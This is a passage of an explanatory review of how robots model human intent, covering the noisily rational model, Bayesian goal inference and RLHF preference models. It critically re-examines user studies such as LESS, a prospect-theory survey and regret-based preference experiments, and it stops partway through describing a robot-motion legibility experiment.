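# Testing models of human intent with human-robot user studies

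## How a robot models what a person wants, and what a user study can check

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with or near people, such as arms that help someone with a motor impairment pick things up, kitchen assistants, and cars in traffic. Many of these robots use a model of human intent, which mathematically relates a person's goal to the movements that person is likely to make. The robot can use the model to predict behaviour from a goal or to estimate a goal from behaviour. To test such a model, researchers often run user studies, in which they recruit people, typically roughly ten to a hundred, to work with a robot, watch one, or make choices on a screen.

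A person and a robot arm share a table with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right. The person wants one cup, and the robot has to fetch the other. Its camera shows the person's hand but not which cup they want. When the hand has moved a few centimetres to the left, the robot has to estimate how likely it is that the person wants the red cup. If it waits until the person grasps a cup, it will be certain, but by then it could have been halfway to the blue one. If it acts at once and guesses wrong, both will reach for the same cup.

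### From a want to a probability

A robot's software represents a person's intent as either a goal or a reward function. A goal is one item on a list, such as a red cup or a blue cup. A reward function scores outcomes or movements by how much the designers assume the person wants them, and it can represent preferences that no list of end points would capture. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug from a start to a finish. The tasks differed in how the arm should carry the mug. In one, it had to keep the mug low over the table so that the mug would not break if it slipped. In the others, it had to keep the mug away from a laptop or from the person's own body.

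A goal is easy to convert into a reward function. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who steer a robot arm with a game controller. A command scores higher the more it shortens the distance to the target object, with a small penalty for the effort it takes.

What remains is how reliably a person acts on the want. The usual answer is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, after a distribution of the same shape in physics. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

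P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Suppose the person at the table wants the red cup, and moving the hand left has a reward of 2 while moving it right has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the model gives "left" a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and "right" 0.27. With β = 0, both exponentials equal 1, so each movement has a probability of 0.5. With β = 3, "left" gets 0.95, and as β grows further the modelled person practically never errs. Only β times the gap between the rewards matters here, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. Halving the gap and doubling β would also leave the probabilities unchanged, which is one reason why behaviour alone does not determine a unique reward function.

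The noisily rational formula is older than its use in robots. In mathematical psychology, Luce's choice rule gives every option a positive number for its desirability, and the probability of picking an option is its number divided by the total for all options. If desirability is the exponential of reward, this rule becomes the noisily rational formula. Luce's rule suits options that are separate and unlike one another, but possible arm movements vary continuously. Bobu and colleagues object that near-copies of one option then distort the predictions, which is known as the duplicates problem.

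The method of inferring goals from choices came from cognitive science. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people who watch someone move work out that person's goal by running a model of planning in reverse. The planner in their model follows the same exponential rule with the same β.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula by assuming that a person settles for choices whose reward is, on average, within a set distance of the best available. Many patterns of choice fit this description. The exponential formula gives the most random of them, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The larger the distance the person accepts, the lower the β. This derivation is a decent reason for a modeller to start with the formula, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

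Learning from human comparisons of AI outputs rests on the same assumption. A person picks one of two robot movements, and the learning system treats the pick as a noisily rational choice between the two. Jeon and colleagues extend this idea to a person who switches the robot off, since that person could have left it running.

Liu and colleagues describe the model as widely used in shared autonomy, the branch of robotics in which a person and a robot control the same machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses it as the lowest level of a more elaborate model. The simplest modelled person follows the exponential rule without considering the robot, while a more sophisticated one chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer from them.

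### Running the model backwards

The robot does not know which cup the person wants, so it starts with a probability of one half on each. If the person wants the blue cup, the rewards swap, so moving right is worth 2 and moving left is worth 1. When the hand moves left, the model gives that movement a probability of 0.73 if the goal is the red cup and 0.27 if it is the blue one. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each goal by the probability of the observed movement under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.5 × 0.73 for the red cup and 0.5 × 0.27 for the blue, so the probability of the red cup becomes 0.73. After a second, independent movement to the left, the products are proportional to 0.73 × 0.73 and 0.27 × 0.27, or roughly 0.53 and 0.07, and the probability of the red cup rises to about 0.88. If the second movement had gone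 right, the two movements would have cancelled out and each cup would be back at one half.

This calculation requires the observed decisions to be independent. Two video frames from a single sweep of the arm are hardly two decisions, and a robot that counts them as two reaches a probability of 0.88 when the evidence supports only 0.73. The result also depends on the assumed β. If the person behaves with β = 1 but the robot's software assumes β = 3, one leftward movement raises the robot's estimate to 0.95. The robot will then be wrong 27% of the time, although its estimate implies an error rate of 5%.

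Some movements carry no information about the person's goal. If both cups are in the same direction from the hand, the first part of the reach is equally probable under either goal, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each at one half. Liu and colleagues built their experiments around nearly this case, using two small boxes 8 cm apart that required almost the same approach. The same problem arises in cooking, since pancakes and muffins both begin with batter. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses its actions to bring the person sooner to a point where the candidate recipes call for different next steps.

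Their robot also shows that Bayesian goal inference does not require the exponential formula. For each dish, it stores several ways a person might cook it and averages over them with equal weights to get the probability of the next action. As in the cup example, the robot starts with a finite list of equally probable goals and assumes that the person never switches goals midway.

People sometimes change goals. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model with a single fixed goal can explain her path only with a low β, which amounts to treating her behavior as erratic. A model that allows changes of goal, or errands on the way to a final goal, can explain the path in other ways. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes how the person really behaves. Misspecification doesn't show up in the calculation,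 because Bayes' rule returns probabilities that add up to one whether or not any of the candidate explanations is right.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Papers on these models often don't distinguish between three claims, which makes it easy to mistake success on one for success on all. The claim about behaviour is that people choose and move as the model predicts. The claim about inference is that the goal or reward function the robot infers matches what the person wanted. The claim about performance is that a robot does its job better with the model than without it.

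A model can predict behaviour perfectly and still leave the robot unable to infer the goal, as happens when the two cups stand in line. It can also predict behaviour wrongly and still lead the robot to the right goal. In the cup example, the same cup is likelier after any run of movements for every β above zero, and β changes only how confident the robot becomes. A study that only counts how often the robot's top guess was right would therefore give the same score to robots that assume β = 1 and β = 3, though at most one of them predicts the person's movements correctly.

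Task performance is even less direct evidence of how well a robot models a person. *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) compares two household tasks from earlier research. When a person and a robot made tea together, success depended on how quickly the person understood the robot's motion. A model of human limb movements would have made no difference, since people could handle their own objects as they saw fit. When a person and a robot unloaded a dish rack and passed things from hand to hand, such a model was key. A robot could therefore have done well at the tea task with a very poor model of how people move their arms. A correct inference can also fail to improve performance, for example when the robot infers which cup a person wants only after the person has picked it up.

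The arm study by Liu and colleagues provides evidence only about performance. Their robot moved in a way that made its guess about the user's goal obvious. With it, 15 people used 27% less control effort than with standard assistance but took 12% longer to do the task, so whether it performed better depends on the measure. The robot's software contained the noisily rational model, but the researchers did not measure whether users' commands followed it. They also did not directly test the case in which the robot is confident and wrong. The reduction in effort may be due more to the clarity of the motion than to any accuracy in the model of the user.

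Bobu and colleagues separated claims about behaviour from claims about inference more carefully than most. To test behaviour, they had 80 people recruited online choose among paths on a grid. They tested inference in simulation, where they could specify the true reward function and check whether the robot recovered it. The robot's inference was better when it assumed the same choice rule that had generated the demonstrations, whichever rule that was. A correct model of behaviour therefore does improve inference, at least for simulated people. In the study with a real robot arm and 12 participants, they had no independent record of what each person wanted. They measured only how consistent the robot's conclusions were across different samples of possible movements, which does not establish whether those conclusions were correct.

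Another kind of study tests how people interpret someone else's movements, rather than how they move when they want something themselves, so it tests none of these claims directly. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, gave 47 people a similar task online. The participants' judgements departed from full inverse planning when many plans led to the same goal.

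### What happens in a user study

A user study compares conditions, which are versions of a situation that differ in the factor being studied. One condition normally serves as the baseline, and Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, warn against picking a weak baseline that any new method would beat. In the arm study by Liu and colleagues, the baseline was standard assistance. Each participant steered the arm to one of the two boxes ten times, five times per condition in random order, without knowing which condition was running. The researchers assigned the target box at random, so they knew the goal on every trial.

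This is a within-participants design, meaning each person experiences every condition. Someone who always pushes the stick hard does so under both versions, so comparing the two cancels out the habit, and the study needs fewer people. However, people get used to a robot or grow tired of it, which can make the second condition look better or worse than it is. Researchers counter this by randomizing the order of the conditions.

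In a between-participants design, each person experiences only one condition, and researchers compare the groups. Bobu and colleagues used this design for their grid paths, where a person who had already chosen from the smaller set might have repeated that answer when shown the larger one. However, differences between the people in each group add noise to the result.

The number of trials can make a study's evidence look stronger than it is. Fifteen people doing ten trials each produce 150 trials, but five trials from one person mostly provide information about that person, so Liu and colleagues averaged each person's five trials in each condition before comparing the two conditions.

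A user study can measure both what people do and what they report. Liu and colleagues recorded how hard participants pushed the stick and how long the task took, and had them rate on ten-point scales how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it. Hoffman and Zhao recommend using both types of measure because each misleads in a different way. People may answer a questionnaire in a way that makes them look good, and behaviour is ambiguous. For example, someone who stands close to a robot may feel safe or may just be curious about it.

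Samples are small mostly for practical reasons. A robot arm can work with only one participant at a time, and the participant may need practice first, as in the mug study. Safety also limits what a study can measure. In a screen-based version with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway to ask which goal the robot had inferred. They dropped the question with the real arm because stopping it mid-movement would have disrupted the interaction and raised the risk to participants. Online studies cost less and recruit participants faster, but they usually replace the robot with photos or videos.

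Hoffman and Zhao note that researchers have also commonly chosen the number of participants by intuition, earlier practice or rules of thumb. Across the 84 studies in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020), the average sample was 60 people with a standard deviation of about 75, so a few large studies probably pull the average up. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (November 2026) had 32 participants, a few more than its sample-size calculations required.

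## Choice experiments: does the model predict which option people pick?

The most direct way to test a claim about behaviour is to show people a few options and count how many pick each one. The noisily rational model calculates the probability of each choice from the rewards, so researchers must first specify how much reward participants attach to each option, which they cannot observe. In the experiments below, they estimated it from a separate group of people, offered points or money and assumed that more is better, or taught participants a scoring rule. When a prediction fails, either the choice rule or the assumed reward may be wrong, and in some of these studies researchers cannot tell which.

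### Why near-copies distort the predictions

A person can reach a goal by passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The noisily rational model gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more routes on the right, almost identical to the existing one there, all four have the same reward, so the model gives each 0.25. The predicted chance of going left halves, although the left route has not changed. Bobu and colleagues set out to fix this duplicates problem.

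The flaw comes from Luce's choice rule, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on which other options are available. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), a paper on AI decision models, traces the standard objection to Debreu's 1960 review of Luce. It also describes Tversky's 1972 answer, a theory in which people discard options that lack some feature they care about, so similar options compete mainly with each other. The same problem arises when training language models. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. A model that gives "dog" and "cat" a half each will give all three words a third each once "feline" is added, so "dog" becomes less likely even though "feline" is a synonym for "cat".

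For a robot the problem is harder to avoid, because every arm movement has near-copies and some have many more than others. A movement through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few, while one through open space has many. The noisily rational model then predicts movement through open space partly because there are more such movements to choose from. The robot also learns too little from a demonstrated movement with many near-copies, since so many alternatives would have scored about as well, and too much from one with few.

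Bobu and colleagues call their replacement LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides the exponentiated reward of each path by the density of similar paths:

P(path) is proportional to exp(reward of path) / density around path

A path's density is the sum of its similarity to every available path, including itself. Two paths are most similar when they have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and similarity falls along a bell curve as their features become more different. The width of that curve determines how close two paths must be to count as alike. The method automatically chooses the width at which the curves best describe how a sample of paths is spread out.

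If every path has the same density, dividing by it changes nothing and LESS reduces to the noisily rational model. If three paths are exact copies and a fourth is unlike them, each copy has three times the density of the fourth, so the three together get the same total weight as a single path.

LESS corrects only one of the failures of Luce's rule. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), which tests an AI model for that same failure, lists others that researchers have found in people. One is the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it is added to the list. LESS predicts that they will choose it less often, because the inferior version resembles the better one and so raises its density.

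### The browser study behind LESS

The control version of the study showed a grid with an obstacle in the middle and a path around each side. The two paths were the same colour and mirror images of each other. A third, longer path ran through the obstacle and served as an attention check. The experimental version added two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the first. Of the 80 people recruited, three failed the attention check, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the experimental group.

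The researchers did not know how participants valued the left and right paths, so they used the control group to measure any preference. In that group, 19 of 40 participants (47.5%) went left, so the odds of going left were 19/21, or 0.905. Under the noisily rational model, these odds equal the exponentiated reward of the left path divided by that of the right path. With three right-hand paths, the model therefore predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, of participants will go left. LESS counts the three right-hand paths as one, so it predicts 0.905/(0.905 + 1), or 47.5%, the same as in the control group.

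In the experimental group, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts are from a prediction, gave 6.27 for the noisily rational model (p < 0.05) and 0.72 for LESS (p = 0.4). The counts differed significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction but not from that of LESS.

The lack of a significant difference is weak support for LESS, since a small enough study will show no significant difference from almost any prediction. Bobu and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether a result lies within a stated distance of a prediction. Researchers normally fix that distance beforehand, but this team had no basis for choosing one, so they reported the smallest distance at which the test would pass. It was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the noisily rational model, or about 16 and 28 percentage points when there are two outcomes.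 LESS does better, but its prediction could still be off by about 16 points, which is too much to call it equivalent to the true value.

Both models did worse on the individual paths, because participants preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two. The chi-square values rose to 9.72 for the noisily rational model, which is still significant, and 5.76 for LESS (p = 0.12). Bobu and colleagues suspect that a feature missing from the models, such as distance from the obstacle, influenced the choices.

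### Allowing for the uncertainty in the prediction

The chi-square test treats the prediction of 23% as exact, but it is an estimate from 40 people. If a few more people in the control group had gone left, the prediction would have been higher and closer to what happened. The following calculation is new to this report and allows for chance variation in both groups.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who went left to people who went right. On this scale, Luce's rule predicts the same shift regardless of people's initial preference. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* uses the same property to test the effect of adding copies of an option. Under this rule, adding one copy of the rival option should lower the log-odds by ln 2 (0.69), and adding two should lower them by ln 3 (1.10).

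- The control group's log-odds were ln(19/21) = −0.10 and the experimental group's were ln(15/22) = −0.38, so the observed shift was −0.28.
- The noisily rational model predicts −1.10, which is 0.82 away from the observed shift.
- The standard error of the shift is the square root of 1/19 + 1/21 + 1/15 + 1/22, or 0.46.
- Dividing 0.82 by 0.46 gives z = 1.77 and a two-sided p of 0.08.
- LESS predicts no shift, which gives z = −0.61 and p = 0.54.

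The evidence against the noisily rational model is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% interval for the shift, −1.19 to 0.62, includes both predictions, although the noisily rational one is only just inside it. The published claim that people's choices differed significantly from that model's prediction depends on treating an estimate as if it were exact.

The best estimate of the shift is still much closer to LESS's prediction than to the noisily rational model's. If each model is allowed its best-fitting preference between left and right, the counts are about four times as probable under LESS, which is mild evidence in its favour. Debreu's objection and the paper's simulations of robot inference don't depend on this study.

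Two features of the design limit the study more than its sample size does. First, Bobu and colleagues set the densities by hand, at one for the left path and three for each right-hand path, so they did not test the bell curve or its automatic width on people. Second, the study compared only two ways of counting the three right-hand paths, as three options or as one. Densities between one and three for those paths give predictions anywhere from 23% to 47.5%, and a density of about 2.3 would match the observed 41%.

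Each person also chose only once, and the prediction assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. Suppose instead that everyone follows the noisily rational model, but 47.5% of people prefer the left at odds of 100 to 1 and the rest prefer the right just as strongly. Adding two right-hand paths would then lower the share going left only from 48% to about 46%, because hardly anyone is undecided enough for the extra paths to matter. That result would look like support for LESS even though every individual followed the rival model. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need repeated choices from the same people.

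### When most people choose the option with the lower expected reward

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied choices with uncertain outcomes by surveying 30 people online. Participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a traffic light as it turned yellow. Running the red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and also bring a fine. The survey varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), the time allowed to answer (eight seconds or no limit) and the information about the risk. Questions gave no figure, the percentage, or the number of times the light had turned red for previous cars that accelerated (19 out of 380).

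In every version, most participants chose to stop. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95%, but accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance was 5%. Inattention doesn't explain this, because participants picked the better option in 93% of trials when the expected rewards were far apart.

In the second survey, 50 people chose which of two cup towers they would build with a robot. The stable tower earned 20 points for certain. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. Participants learned the odds from videos in which all five stable towers stood and one of five unstable towers did. A large majority chose the stable tower.

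If reward means expected points, no setting of the noisily rational model can predict that people choose the worse of two options more than half the time. In the model, the odds of choosing the worse option are exp(−β × gap in reward), which never exceed one because β cannot be negative. The model's closest prediction is an even split, at β = 0, and raising β makes the prediction worse.

Kwon and colleagues replaced expected points with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It describes how people perceive gains, losses and chances. In their version, the calculation runs as follows:

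1. Each gain R becomes R^α, with α between 0 and 1. When α is below one, large gains count for less than their face value. Losses get an exponent of their own and a multiplier, which makes them loom larger than gains if it exceeds one.
2. Each probability p of a gain becomes w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ also between 0 and 1. When γ is below one, the curve typically inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones. Losses have a separate curve.
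3. For gains, the model ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The best gets the weight w(p₁), the next gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Losses work the same way from the worst outcome up. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one.
4. Multiplying each transformed reward by its weight and adding the results gives the perceived value of the option. The perceived values then go into the same exponential formula as before, with the same β.

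With illustrative values of α = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, the stable tower has a perceived value of 20^0.7, or 8.1. For the unstable tower, 105^0.7 is 26.0 and the 20% chance counts as 26%, so the perceived value is 6.8. With β = 1, the model predicts a 0.80 probability of choosing the stable tower, compared with 0.27 under the noisily rational model with the same β.

Prospect theory's prediction that people pick the stable tower depends heavily on the fitted parameters. With α = 0.9 and the same γ, the stable tower is worth 14.8 and the unstable one 17.2, so the model favours the gamble. The model inflates small chances, which makes the unstable tower more attractive, so any preference for the stable one has to come from how it shrinks large gains.

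### A model that could not have failed

Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed shares match. They reported its logarithm, so lower scores are better. In the tower survey, their risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model scored −1.3. Across the driving questions, the scores were −5.7 and −3.3. The risk-aware model's advantage in driving came entirely from the low-risk questions, and the two models did about equally well when the light was likely to turn red.

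The researchers computed these scores on the same choices they used to fit the models. The noisily rational model has one free parameter, β, and the risk-aware model has six. The tower survey involves no losses, so three of the six have no effect there, but the other three only need to fit one number, the share of people who chose the stable tower. They can fit any share, so the model would have scored just as well if most people had picked the unstable tower. In the researchers' own simulation, the risk-aware model also fitted invented drivers who recklessly accelerate when the light will almost certainly turn red. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could overfit and point out that both models learned from the same amount of data, but this does not offset the risk-aware model's greater flexibility.

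A separate problem is that the significance tests appear to count samples of the models' parameters rather than people, though the paper does not state what they count. For the tower survey it reports t(29) = −13.1, which in a paired test implies 30 pairs, yet 50 people took part. According to a footnote, the researchers fitted each model by drawing 30 independent samples of its parameters. The driving survey's t(239) also fits this explanation. It implies 240 pairs, which is 30 samples for each of the eight situations, out of twelve, that gave participants a probability. If the tests do count parameter samples, the p-values mean little, because the researchers could have multiplied t by ten with the same participants by drawing a hundred times as many samples.

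A rough test that counts people is possible. The noisily rational model's best prediction is an even split, and its score of −1.3 measures how far the real split was from even. If the logarithms are natural, about 85% of participants, or 42 or 43 of the 50, chose the stable tower. If people were equally likely to choose either tower, the probability of so lopsided a result would be less than one in a hundred thousand. This calculation is also new. It confirms that a noisily rational model of expected points fails in the tower survey, but it does not support prospect theory in particular.

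It also leaves open whether the exponential rule or the assumed reward was wrong. The two towers differed by one expected point out of 21. If people value points even slightly less than proportionally (α below 0.97, with no distortion of probabilities), the stable tower becomes the better option, and the ordinary noisily rational formula predicts that most people will choose it. The formula makes the same prediction if the reward function includes a small dislike of seeing a tower collapse.

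The better evidence is in the paper's appendix, where 17 people each played two maze games. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze and scored them on that person's moves in the other. Because the scored moves were held out from the fitting, extra parameters no longer guaranteed a better score. The risk-aware model still did better (p < 0.05), and this time the significance test used people as the unit of comparison.

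People's choices in the mazes also showed a pattern that is harder to explain by adjusting the value of points. Twelve of the 17 took a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen gave up a higher expected reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10, so at least ten people did both. Both the risk-seeking first choice and the risk-averse second one make sense if people give a 5% chance too much weight, as prospect theory proposes. The evidence is limited to 17 people and two mazes, but their choices could have contradicted the model.

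Fitting each person separately is also difficult. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, two participants chose the same action on every trial, so the researchers could not estimate their parameters. The estimates for the others differed from person to person. A pooled share does not show such differences, which a robot working with one person would need to know. For example, a split of 85 to 15 could come from people who would each pick the stable tower 85% of the time, or from a population in which 85% always pick it.

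### Judging two stretches of behaviour

Most systems that teach robots from comparisons between two short clips of behaviour assume that people judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* but kept the exponential rule.

One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably say the second shows better driving.

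Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, it is:

regret = best total reward available from the start − (reward earned during the clip + best total reward still available at its end)

Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a probability of one half of being picked. The first clip has a regret of zero because it contains no mistakes, while the second has a regret of 4 because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, the regret model gives the first clip a probability of 0.98.

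To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. They taught participants the scoring rule, which included $50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep and a small cost for each move. Participants drove the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers excluded people who showed poor understanding, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained.

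The researchers gave each model one free parameter, a scaling factor on the rewards that plays the same role as β. They fitted it on nine-tenths of the judgements and scored the model on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used as the test. The average loss, where lower is better, was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers that people gave. Regret did better in a fair comparison, but neither model predicted individual answers very well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can beat a coin flip on those answers.

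Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which partial return cannot explain.

The pairs of clips were not a random sample, because Knox and colleagues added a second batch solely to help the partial-return model learn a usable reward function. Without that batch, the model produced behaviour worse than random driving, because partial return can predict the same preferences from reward functions that lead to different behaviour. For example, adding two points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But it can also turn a loss of one point per step into a gain of one point, and a robot that gains from every step gets the highest total by never reaching its destination. Regret does not have this problem because it changes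 when the best course of action changes.

The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise the best course of action. The delivery game was deliberately made hard enough that people sometimes could not. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) relaxes the assumption by adding the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people need to understand only how the behaviour they are watching is likely to continue.

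### Changing the person to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, picking a preference model and trying to make people follow it. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the family of methods that learn from such comparisons. The researchers used the same delivery game and randomly assigned participants to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret.

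In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret while participants compared the clips. In another, they taught participants to calculate the quantity, had them practise and corrected their answers. In a variant, they taught people the rule in the delivery game and then tested them in a new game about a spaceship. The smallest intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

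The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched each model's choice. The researchers applied the models without noise, so each model always picked the clip with the better score.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return, control → steered | Match with regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
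| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score and training people in the same game clearly moved both measures. Training for regret did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and participants in that group reported more trouble focusing than those trained on partial return. Rewording the question shifted judgements towards partial return but not towards regret. In a further experiment, where the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes instead moved people significantly towards regret.

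The control groups are the most informative evidence on the claim about natural behaviour because nobody steered them. In all four experiments in the table, regret matched their judgements better than partial return did. This repeats the 2022 result with new participants and, in one case, a new game, although some of the same researchers worked on both studies.

The results for the steered groups call for more caution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their tests on individual judgements, about 500 per group in the training experiment, which came from only ten people. They also chose the reward scale that best fitted each set of judgements, then scored the model on the same set. This matters less than in the driving survey, because the scale is a single parameter and the percentages in the table don't use it.

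Exclusions are a bigger worry. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred a clip ending in disaster to one that did not. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The second rule also removes people whose choices neither model would explain well.

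The training experiment changed the question as well as the people answering it. After training, people in the partial-return group chose the path with the highest "score so far", so a correct answer shows that they can add up a score, not that they prefer the path. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that a higher score so far made a path better, this group averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 for the regret group's rule. Some of them evidently chose paths they didn't think were better.

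Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the method as a way to change how people express their preferences without changing their underlying reward function. Their experiments could not check whether the reward function stays the same, because the researchers had taught participants which one to use. The approach is still reasonable for people hired to label clips, since labels communicate preferences better when the labeler and the learning algorithm interpret them the same way. But once people have been trained to follow the model, a close match with their choices is no longer evidence that the model describes people. The training also doesn't help a robot predict someone who never received it, such as an oncoming driver at a yellow light.

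*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β from one judgement to the next, without changing the person or the exponential formula. A language model estimates the probability that a known bias influenced an answer, and the learning system lowers β for suspect answers so that they count for less. The method reduced bias in the trained models, but the researchers made up the biased answers and recruited no participants. Lowering β also only makes the system disregard an answer. If 85% of people prefer the stable tower, the system can discount their choices as noise, but it cannot learn from them that people dislike the risk.

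## Watching the robot: do people infer goals the way the model says?

In the choice experiments, researchers tested a model of how people make decisions. In studies of robot motion, a person instead watches a robot move and guesses its goal, and researchers test a model of how people make that guess.

Designers of expressive robots assume that a person watching a robot infers its goal by running the noisily rational model backwards, much as a robot does when it watches a person. This assumption matters for any robot that relies on being understood, such as Liu and colleagues' arm. But people can expect a robot to reach in a straight line without reaching that way themselves, so we can't infer much from the assumption about how people move.

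### Why a clear reach is not the expected one

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is legible if it lets a watcher quickly and confidently infer the correct goal, and predictable if it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the distinction to handwriting, which people make clearer for a reader than in a diary.

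Both properties depend on a cost, which measures how inefficient a movement is and works like a reward with the sign reversed. The model assumes that watchers expect each path with probability proportional to exp(−cost), so the most predictable path is the cheapest one. After the robot has moved from its start to some point Q, the watcher's belief is:

P(goal | movement so far) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from Q to goal) / exp(−lowest cost from start to goal)

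A goal is probable if the observed movement is an efficient start toward it. A path's legibility score is the average probability that the watcher assigns to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the blue cup, which is three units to the right of its hand and four units ahead. The red cup is three units to the left and four ahead, so both are five units away. Cost is distance travelled, and the watcher initially considers both cups equally likely goals. If the hand moves one unit straight towards the blue cup, it is 4 units from blue and 4.82 from red. The cost so far is the same for both goals and cancels out, so the probability of blue is 0.69. If the hand instead moves one unit directly right, the distances are 4.47 and 5.66, and the probability rises to 0.77.

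The sideways start makes the goal clearer but lengthens the path from 5 units to 5.47. The model predicts that a watcher who knows the goal will consider this path only exp(−0.47), or about 0.62, times as probable as the straight one. The conflict disappears when the cups are far apart, because a straight reach then makes the goal clear enough.

### The experiment with three characters

To test whether predictability and legibility conflict, the researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching towards one of two nearby objects. Each character had one path that scored higher for predictability and another that scored higher for legibility. The researchers slowed the videos down, and they cropped out the human's head so that gaze would not reveal the goal.

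One group of participants knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched both videos for their character and rated on a seven-point scale how well each matched that path. The other group watched one video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they thought they could name the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

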